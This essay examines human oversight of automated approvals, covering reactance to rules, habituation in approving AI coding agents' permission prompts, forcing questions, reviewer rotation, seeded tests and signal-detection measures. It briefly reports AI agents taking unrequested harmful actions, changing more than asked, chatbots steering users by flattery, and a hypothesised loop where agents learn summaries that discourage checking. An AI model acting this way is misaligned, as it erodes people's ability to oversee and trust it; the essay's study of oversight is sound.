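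Among the 553 professionals, advance notice was associated with better opinions of the explanation. The finance manager's memo gave no advance notice of the rule. Brehm also argued that people are unlikely to feel reactance if they know a restriction is temporary and exceptional. Setting a review date may therefore help, as long as someone reviews the rule then.

The finance manager could have written this instead:

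> From Monday, a change of bank details needs a second person's approval. Last month, a company like ours lost $180,000 because a clerk confirmed a new account by calling a number in the fraudster's email. You still call the supplier and decide whether to put the change forward. I or a colleague on the payments team can give the second approval. You can send us changes one at a time, or together at 11 and 3. If the rule wrongly delays a payment, you can use "Report a mistake". We'll review those reports in June and decide whether to keep the rule.

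Nobody has tested this memo. It is longer than the first and almost as strict, since clerks still can't approve a change alone. But it gives a reason they can argue with and leaves them the part of the job that depends on knowing the supplier. A second approval from a colleague may also feel less like control from above, since Rosenberg and colleagues report that messages from peers tend to provoke less reactance than messages from authorities.

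### Choices that change nothing

If two options are enough to make people feel autonomous, a designer might be tempted to add a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn that a company could create this feeling with "pseudo-choices", or by letting people adjust a system in ways that have little practical effect.

Staff might not notice weaker protection for some time, because people in Yan's trial of standing rules felt about as much in control with it as with stronger protection.

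A button that doesn't affect whether a payment goes out could make a clerk's dull job feel more meaningful, but only if the clerk believes something false about their own work. Few employers would be willing to explain the button honestly to the person clicking it. The button also does harm when something goes wrong, because the log shows that the clerk chose to allow the payment. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the clerk wasn't morally responsible for it, so the company would have someone to blame, but the button wouldn't have protected it.

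A sham choice can also fail to make staff feel they have a choice. If the clerk refuses a payment and sees it on the bank statement the next day, they have lost the choice and learned that the company misled them about it. In the study of 553 professionals, lower trust was associated with more retaliation. Discovering a fake option would probably damage trust more than an honest ban would, though none of these studies tested that.

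A small choice can still be real. A clerk who chooses the order in which to process invoices has little effect on risk, but does control the order and may value that. The choice becomes a sham only if the company presents it as control over whether a payment is safe.

The owner can check an option by asking what would happen if the clerk chose it. If managers overturn nearly every refusal, or if "Report a mistake" sends reports to an inbox that nobody opens, the clerk doesn't really have that option, and the owner should make it work or remove it. When the company has already decided, the honest design is a notice with a button marked "I've read this". The log should record the click as confirmation that the clerk read the notice, and name the person who made the decision.

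Faas and colleagues think jobs with only one real option could realistically come about, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight. An organisation that wants full automation might try to comply by hiring people to click the only button available, but Article 14 of the Act requires that they be able to override the AI, and a screen with one button wouldn't let them.

### Reactance, habituation or saving effort?

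People may bypass prompts for reasons other than reactance. Nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many were probably tired of interruptions rather than angry, and others may have stopped noticing the content of the prompts (habituation).

The reason matters because the remedies differ. Here is what each would lead one to expect.

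| | Reactance | Habituation | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person remembers | The prompt, and why they object to it | Often very little | The prompt, and how long it takes |
| When it starts | Soon after a new restriction or a harsh message | Gradually, over many similar prompts | When the safe route gets slower or a deadline is near |
| Extra work to avoid the rule | Sometimes | No | Only if it saves more work later |
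| What should help | A good reason, a real alternative | Fewer prompts, or one that looks different | A faster safe route |

These are predictions from the theories, and none of the studies above tested them as a way to diagnose why someone bypassed a rule. The third row is probably the most informative. If the clerk spends fifteen minutes paying an invoice by hand to avoid a one-click request, habituation is a poor explanation, because the clerk clearly noticed the rule. The clerk may still be trying to save effort if the finance manager usually takes two days to reply.

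The company could test these two explanations by changing one thing at a time. For a month, the finance manager answers every question about bank details within ten minutes and leaves the memo as it is. If the manual payments stop, the delay was probably the problem. If they continue, the manager could send the new memo while still answering within ten minutes. If manual payments then drop, that suggests the clerks objected to how the company had imposed the rule. In a team of three, one person's holiday could produce the same pattern, so the owner should also ask the clerks what happened.

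The questionnaire items can help with that conversation. A clerk who finds the prompt annoying but doesn't think it makes decisions for them is probably short of time. One who gives it a high score for both annoyance and making decisions for them is more likely to feel reactance. The answers should be anonymous where the team is large enough, because a clerk who admits to paying invoices by hand is admitting to breaking a rule.

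The causes can also occur together. In the study of personal devices, people who found compliance more burdensome felt a greater threat to their freedom, so a slow approval process can produce reactance as well as shortcuts. A faster process might reduce both. The company wouldn't learn which had mattered more, but it may not need to know that to get payments going through approval again.

The clerk who paid by hand had phoned the supplier and confirmed the account, and may have judged correctly that the payment was safe and the rule too broad. If so, calling the decision reactance would make it easy to ignore a sound objection. The manual payment was still a mistake, because it left no record and avoided a check that might catch the next fraud. But the finance manager should look at the evidence for the account before deciding why the clerk did it.

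## How decisions change when they become routine

A clerk who pays an invoice by hand to get around a rule has at least noticed the rule. By the fortieth prompt of the day, the same clerk might click "Approve both" without noticing that the account is new. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones.

### One dangerous command in each session

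Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

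The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A company that used both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a small gain from adding a second reviewer. But those 116 commands may have been harder to recognise, and someone who knew the project might have done better.

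The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show that command, those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the people who click through prompts fastest.

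Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so tiredness during the session can't explain most of the failures. The testers may have learned to click through prompts in their ordinary work, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine. A developer whose own project is at risk has more reason to stop and read, so 13.6% could be too low for real work.

Anthropic also sells auto mode, the alternative to constant prompts. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that it resists planted instructions.

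The biggest gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the same test. A reviewer who refused everything would be useless but would still have caught all 1,053 commands. The March figure for auto mode, 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked, came from other work and an earlier version of the classifier. The August article cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

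Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison draws on real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different jobs.

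### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) looks for a slower change in real work. It studies pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that somebody reviews before they become part of a project. The paper follows 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, and who together completed 11,429 reviews over seven months.

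Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the first tenth with the last.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

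People also took longer to respond. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the requests mostly spent longer in a queue, though the increase could mean that people read more carefully.

The paper considers three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely. The paper favours the last, combined with a growing workload, because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many as before.

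However, better code could produce the same pattern. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to criticise, so if the agents made fewer mistakes, the same people would approve more and comment less. The four main agents in the study all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

Their other checks found that the typical pull request didn't get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this could also happen if only the agents were improving. The best evidence against that explanation is a statistical model in which approval rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. If the agents were improving, approval should have risen with the date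 too. Still, the date and the number of reviews increase together for every reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

If its clerks started approving more payments, the payments company would face the same ambiguity and could resolve it only by checking whether the payments were sound. Salerno and colleagues likewise argue that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

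### Careful people approve without reading too

Choosing careful reviewers may not prevent the problem. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved actions without close review. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which wasn't a reliable difference.

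Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did.

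People who rely heavily on agents probably hear more stories about incidents and see more prompts, so this pattern isn't good reason to conclude that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The answers are also self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. But they suggest that a training course about past disasters won't be enough to keep the clerk reading.

Inspecting the exact lines an agent had changed was a more promising habit. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. They may be more careful in general, or having something concrete to compare may make checking easier.

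### Repetition and rarity

Older research on habituation helps explain why routine makes people miss things. Using brain scans, the information-systems researchers Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that the brain responds less to a security warning after repeated viewings. The person may still be looking at the screen, but they process the warning as something they have already seen.

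The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied how people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. People miss a larger share of the targets when few of the images contain one, partly because they learn to expect the answer "nothing here" and become readier to give it.

Habituation and the effect of rarity can occur separately. A clerk could get used to a screen even if half of the payments were fraudulent, and could miss a rare fraud even if every prompt looked different. A new layout might therefore reduce habituation without helping clerks catch rare frauds.

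*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players made 409,000 timed decisions about a coding agent's commands. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Of Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command, 86% missed it. The difference fits the rare-target effect but doesn't prove it, because the players also knew they were looking for threats.

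The game also suggests that people can miss the danger in a new request if it looks familiar. Three threats used ordinary-looking commands that begin with `npm run`, which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Players approved these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code. Staff could approve a fraudulent invoice for the same reason if it looks like last month's.

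### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests to the payments team are dangerous, far fewer than in the earlier examples. With 96 prompts a day, the team would see a dangerous request about once every ten working days. A clerk who approved everything without reading would be right 99.9% of the time.

Checking every request for three minutes would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each dangerous one. If each dangerous request would cost the company $50,000, the checks are worth the time, but they won't feel worthwhile to the clerk, who spends hour after hour finding nothing.

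Here is what would happen if the rates from Anthropic's tests applied.

| Who reviews | Dangerous requests caught, out of 10 | Harmless requests refused, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| People early in a session | 1.7 | Not measured |
| People after 50 prompts | 0.5 | Not measured |
| Auto mode | 8.9 | About 40 |

The two figures for auto mode come from different tests, and all the rates come from coding, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows a useful way to combine software with people. Auto mode would flag about 49 requests, nearly one in five of them dangerous. A clerk who reviewed only those would no longer be looking for something very rare, and would have time to phone every supplier involved. The one dangerous request that auto mode missed would still get through.

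The approval rate would be almost useless for judging how well people reviewed requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them and someone who never read them would approve 100%. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in its August article it reported 97%. If the payments team refused 3% of its 10,000 requests, at least 290 of those 300 refusals would be of harmless requests, and the team might still have missed all ten dangerous ones.

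### Ways to keep people alert

In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that routine approval weakens people's skills as well as their attention. They build on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, known as the irony of automation. As machines take over more of a job, the people supervising them get less practice at it and are least prepared when they have to step in. A clerk who no longer matches invoices by hand may gradually forget what a wrong one looks like.

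The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that discourage checking. The paper argues that this could happen but reports no experiment. It collects many proposed remedies, such as making people think before they approve and moving them between tasks.

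### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts. This difference doesn't show that they judge plans more accurately. Plans may contain more to object to, and a developer may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way.

Wu and colleagues' survey makes that second explanation more plausible. Developers said they stepped in mainly because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People can spot a misunderstanding by reading a plan, but the plan may not include the dangerous command. To test whether people judge plans better, researchers would have to put the same faults into plans and prompts, then count the faults people missed and the sound proposals they refused.

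Approving plans reduces interruptions, but somebody has to read each plan, and the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. They also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work before showing the reviewer all the changes at once, which avoids this problem if nothing takes effect before the review.

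Nobody seems to have tested whether people keep reading plans closely after months of approving them. Approving a plan that lists the same 40 suppliers every month could become as routine as approving any prompt. The owner could put the changes first, as in "two new invoices over $10,000, one new bank account, 37 suppliers unchanged", so that the clerk doesn't have to find them.

### Changing how a warning looks

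If people stop noticing a warning because it always looks the same, a designer can vary its colours, layout or wording. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier security research which found that this can slow habituation, but that better-designed warnings still don't prevent every unsafe action. A varied warning will therefore probably still lose its effect, but later than a fixed one would.

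New colours are easy to add, but constant change has drawbacks. The clerk benefits from finding the account number in the same place each time, and would have more trouble spotting a forged prompt if the real ones kept changing. It seems better to keep the layout fixed and change the screen only when the facts are unusual. For example, the title could mention that an account is new, as long as most prompts don't involve new accounts.

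The timing of a warning may matter as much as its appearance. The same review describes a brain-scan study in which people tended to disregard warnings that interrupted another task, because the two competed for attention. They disregarded the warnings substantially less when these appeared at a less disruptive moment. If a payment is on hold, the warning about it can wait until, for instance, the clerk has finished a phone call.

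Some designs temporarily block the risky option. In one study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, this made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. For payments, the "Approve" button could stay disabled until the clerk opens the supplier's account history. The company should do this only for unusual payments, or opening the history will become another automatic click.

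### Asking for a reason before approval

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. They also propose that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, because seeing it first can sway their judgement.

Neither idea has been tested directly on people approving agents' actions. The closest evidence here comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that involved steering. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from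 either of the other figures.

So the writing added no clear benefit and may have weakened the warning. Each group had about 30 people, too few to tell whether it did. The experiment also involved manipulation in conversation, which is a different problem from payment fraud.

Giving a required reason takes time, and people find ways around it. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, designed a chatbot that wouldn't answer prompts shorter than 20 words. They found that people could easily get around a simple word minimum, so they added a check for repeated text. The hospital staff who typed "CCCC" to override a drug alert used the same kind of shortcut.

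A question with a checkable answer would be harder to fake. Before showing the account the agent proposed, the prompt could ask for the last four digits the supplier gave over the phone. The gate would then compare those digits with the proposed account. This applies Mitchell and colleagues' idea of recording a view first, and it might stay effective for longer than a free-text box because "OK" isn't a valid answer. But a clerk could still copy the digits from the fraudster's email, so the company would need to check some of the calls.

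### Forcing people to think

Requiring people to give a reason is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can continue. In earlier experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did, but that participants liked the most effective versions least.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI plans. Each of the 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After making a first judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

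The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that question. That group's rate was reliably lower than the "what if" group's, but not reliably lower than that of people given no question. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were 55% lower with the assumptions question than with none. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives a company little reason to add either question to its prompts.

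Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, even though it did worse at preventing overreliance. Staff who praise a question that looks thoughtful may therefore be wrong about its effect.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

The drawbacks are easier to establish. Chen and Gero tried six ways of making a chatbot less convenient, including one where users had to hold down four keys to read the answer. All six increased the workload of the 24 participants and the time they took to complete short writing tasks. They also made participants feel that the work was more their own, but had mixed effects on what they remembered. Participants adapted how they worked to each obstacle, and sometimes put their effort into managing the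 interface instead of the task.

None of these experiments followed people through months of the same work, so they can't show whether forcing keeps its effect. Forcing could also lead staff to turn prompts off, a danger Zhong and colleagues saw in frequent prompts. If the payments company tries a forcing question, it should use the question only for the few payments that would do the most damage.

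### Rotating reviewers

Both *Habituation at the Gate* and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person approves so many requests that they stop reading them. Neither tests whether this works. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people alternate between doing a task with and without AI, which could preserve the skills they need to notice mistakes. They propose treating missed seeded tests as one sign that a reviewer needs a break or a different task.

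Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much rotating reviewers within a day could achieve. If the number of prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%, and a change of reviewer fully reversed it, fresh reviewers would catch 1.7 of the ten dangerous requests instead of 0.5, but would still miss more than eight. Rotation can't change the habits reviewers bring with them or the rarity of dangerous requests.

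It also loses some knowledge of the suppliers. A clerk who has dealt with Delmar Packaging for years may notice an odd phrase in an email that a colleague from another team would miss. Two clerks who know the suppliers could swap between approving prompts and matching invoices by hand, perhaps after every 50 prompts. They would need to leave each other a short note about payments on hold, so that the second clerk doesn't approve something the first was still checking.

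Rotation is less effective at preventing slower changes, like the one in the code reviews. Four people sharing the work would each gain experience a quarter as fast, so if experience causes the decline, rotation would only delay it. Nobody seems to have measured how long a reviewer must be away before they start reading closely again.

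## Testing whether the design works

Rotating the clerks might help them catch more bad payments, or it might only make the work less dull. The company can't tell which from its ordinary records, because a missed fraud looks like any other approval until a supplier complains.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight under the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that staff have had training. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set time while someone counts the errors they detect and correctly override. The checklist is cheaper, but a company could pass it with reviewers who approve everything. The empirical test's result may not apply to a different job, so the payments company has to test its own clerks.

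### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose two clerks each review 200 requests, 20 of which are harmful. The first clerk refuses only the 20 harmful requests. The second refuses 20 harmless ones and approves all the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 90%, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a clerk catches harmful requests.

Figures for how often people follow a system's advice have the same weakness. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That is a fair reason to ask, as the paper does, whether the officers were judging independently, but careful officers would also agree with the system 95% of the time if it was right that often.

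The unsafe approval rate does separate the two clerks, at 0% for the first and 100% for the second. But it is also 0% for a clerk who refuses everything and leaves every supplier unpaid. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair it with the legitimate approval rate, which is 100% for the first clerk and 0% for the one who refuses everything.

Tests of automated reviewers also need to measure both how many errors they catch and how much correct work they wrongly reject. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an AI assistant's recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, however much detail the assistant gave about how it had checked its work. But as the assistant gave more detail, one model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, which its catch rate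 alone would not have shown.

### Better judgement or more caution?

In the ledger experiment, people who saw the fuller screens refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. They may have become better at telling the two apart, or just more willing to refuse. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

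The theory assumes that every request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average than harmless ones, but the levels of suspicion overlap. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The reviewer refuses a request when suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion, *c*.

Both are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that they refuse.

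*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets have this function as NORM.S.INV. If *d′* is 0, reviewers refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. If *c* is 0, they approve harmful requests as often as they refuse harmless ones. A positive *c* means they lean towards approval, and a lower *c* means they are readier to refuse.

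With the plain prompt, people refused 54 of 120 harmful requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). The *z* values of these rates are −0.126 and −1.383, so *d′* is −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26, and *c* is half of 1.509, or about 0.75. With the ledger, they refused 91 harmful requests (75.8%) and 17 harmless ones (14.2%), which gives a *d′* of about 1.77 and a *c* of about 0.19.

| Interface | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
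|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who used the ledger were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. If they had only become more cautious, with *d′* still at 1.26 and *c* at 0.19, they would have refused about 67% of the harmful requests and 21% of the harmless ones. They refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones than that.

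The evidence for the extra caution is stronger than the evidence for the gain in *d′*. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a fall in *c* of between 0.30 and 0.84, and a gain in *d′* of between about zero and 1.1. The true ranges are wider, because each person made 12 decisions and a cautious person tends to be cautious in all of them.

Pooling everyone's decisions also hides differences between people. For example, two reviewers might both have a *d′* of 2, but one leans strongly towards approval (*c* = 1) and refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, while the other leans strongly towards refusal (*c* = −1) and refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a *d′* of only 1.28. A company with enough decisions per person should calculate *d′* for each person and then average the results.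 If someone refuses every harmful request, *z* is infinite. A common fix is to replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of harmful requests they saw, so 20 out of 20 becomes 97.5%.

A criterion measured in an experiment probably won't hold at work, because harmful requests are much rarer there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from studies in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to say there was no target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

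Approving payments is a different task from visual search, but if the same shift occurred and *c* rose by 1 for people using the ledger, while *d′* stayed at 1.77, they would catch 38% of harmful requests instead of 76%. An experiment in which half the requests are harmful can therefore help a company choose between two prompts, but the company can't use it to predict how much fraud the clerks will catch.

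### Running seeded tests safely

The company can test the design with seeded tests, which place harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real ones. Airports have long done something similar. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US government's audit office, describes software that adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener spots it.

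The test should cause no harm, whichever button the clerk clicks. In Anthropic's study, the vendor ensured this by changing only the text of a prompt. Doing the same to a real payment's prompt would be riskier, because the clerk's answer would still release or block that payment. The gate should instead create a separate prompt that isn't linked to any payment.

A careful clerk will also phone the supplier, so the security team needs to warn a few real suppliers in advance or answer calls to the test number itself. Someone should keep a list of the live tests so that nobody reports one to the bank as fraud. The company should leave the tests out of its payment statistics and any data it uses to train software.

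The company should tell staff that it runs tests, but not when. This is fairer than testing them in secret, and a clerk who notices a test won't discover that the company has been deceiving them.

The results shouldn't lead to punishment. *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that discusses simulated scam emails, warns that employees who fear for their jobs won't report mistakes. Individual scores also depend heavily on luck. A clerk who catches 75% of tests in the long run and gets two a month will miss both about once every 16 months. At US airports, screeners whose monthly score falls below a target must take remedial training, which makes sense only with many more than two tests a month.

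When a clerk misses a test, the owner should look for the cause in the prompt, the workload and the procedure. EDPS recommends this kind of analysis after real failures, such as asking why a system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, rather than why the controller missed one.

Tests also need to run for weeks, because clerks may be unusually careful in the first few days and their attention can fade as prompts repeat. But if tests run for long enough, staff learn to recognise them. At 40 US airports, a contractor repeated covert tests in which people carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local staff, and officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. In a small company, someone outside the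 payments team should write the tests and replace them regularly.

### How the tests change the reviewers

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and added extra trials that contained a target. In one experiment, students found 74.4% of the targets in the real trials with the extra trials and 68.7% without them. Most of the improvement was for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials, where the share found rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

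If every seeded test in the payments team is an email announcing a new bank account, the clerks may get better at catching those emails but no better at noticing a duplicate supplier record. The measured catch rate would then overstate how well the clerks catch other kinds of fraud. The catch rate may also fall once the tests stop, because dangerous-looking requests will be rarer. With 480 prompts a week and one truly dangerous request every two weeks, two tests a week make dangerous-looking requests five times as common.

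Seeding isn't always better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a test, partly so that they see what they missed. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes people even readier to say "nothing there", but when targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless. The payments gate could show an explanation immediately after each missed test and give no feedback after ordinary approvals.

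### How many tests are enough

If the clerks catch 3 tests out of 20, the catch rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The clerks might be catching as few as one dangerous request in 20, or more than one in three. These intervals use the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
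| 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

A rise from 3 successes in 20 tests to 7 in 20 after a redesign could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the success rate from 50% to 75%, the company needs about 58 tests of each design. At two tests a week, the 116 tests would take just over a year.

Checking a random sample of real requests is even less informative. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items have a defect. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so a single miss changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Adding defective items on purpose fixes this, but somebody then has to weight the results to reflect how common defects really are.

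All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Twenty tests on two clerks provide some evidence about how those two respond, but much less about how a replacement for either would.

### Measuring each option

Seeded tests show whether clerks stop dangerous requests. Other measures are needed to show whether accepting, escalating and contesting work as intended.

| What to measure | How it can mislead |
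|---|---|
| Acceptances that someone later reversed, as a share of those checked | Nobody reverses an acceptance that nobody checks |
| Escalations that changed the outcome | A low share can still be worthwhile if the possible loss is large |
| Time to an answer, both the median and the slowest tenth | Leaving out unanswered questions makes the wait look shorter |
| Contests upheld, and how many changed a rule | A rate of 100% may mean that staff object only when they are certain |
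| Payments on the bank statement with no record at the gate | The gate's own log can't reveal these bypasses |
| Perceived freedom, from the reactance questionnaire | People can feel in control while protection is weak |

The first measure needs a random sample of acceptances. If the company checks only the payments that suppliers complain about, the share it reverses will look far too high, and the company will still miss the frauds that nobody has noticed.

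To know whether an escalation changed the outcome, the company has to know what the clerk would otherwise have done. The clerk could record this on the escalation form by clicking "I'd approve", "I'd refuse" or "I can't tell". If the clerk leaned towards approval and the finance manager refused, the escalation changed the result. If the clerk couldn't tell, the manager's decision settled the question, and the company should count those cases separately.

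The number of escalations is a poor measure by itself, because a tired reviewer may let more dangerous actions through, as in Turan's simulation.

Measures of activity, such as how often clerks open the supplier's email, can also mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people ran tests and inspected an agent's output without producing the evidence that would have exposed its hidden flaw. Their confidence was about the same for every task, even though the share of flaws they found varied a lot. A clerk could likewise open every email and feel confident without ever phoning a supplier.

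### Finding the cause of a bad result

The same result can have several causes that need different remedies. Gaube and colleagues list reasons someone might miss a sign of trouble, including a poorly designed interface, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. Retraining the clerks won't help if the prompt leaves out the account number.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
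|---|---|---|
| No contests at all | The flags are right, staff don't know about the option, or they fear blame | Seed a harmless payment with an obviously wrong flag, then ask staff anonymously why they did or didn't report it |
| Approvals rise over several months | The agent has improved, or clerks have stopped reading | Keep the seeded tests equally difficult and have someone recheck a random sample of approvals |
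| Clerks miss one kind of test | The screen lacks a fact, or clerks overlook it | Show them the same prompt again with plenty of time |
| Clerks catch every test, but a real fraud gets through | Bad luck, or the tests are too easy to recognise | Have an outsider write new kinds of test |
| Clerks refuse more good payments | They are more cautious, or they find the evidence confusing | Compare *d′* and *c* with earlier results, and ask which fact led to each refusal |
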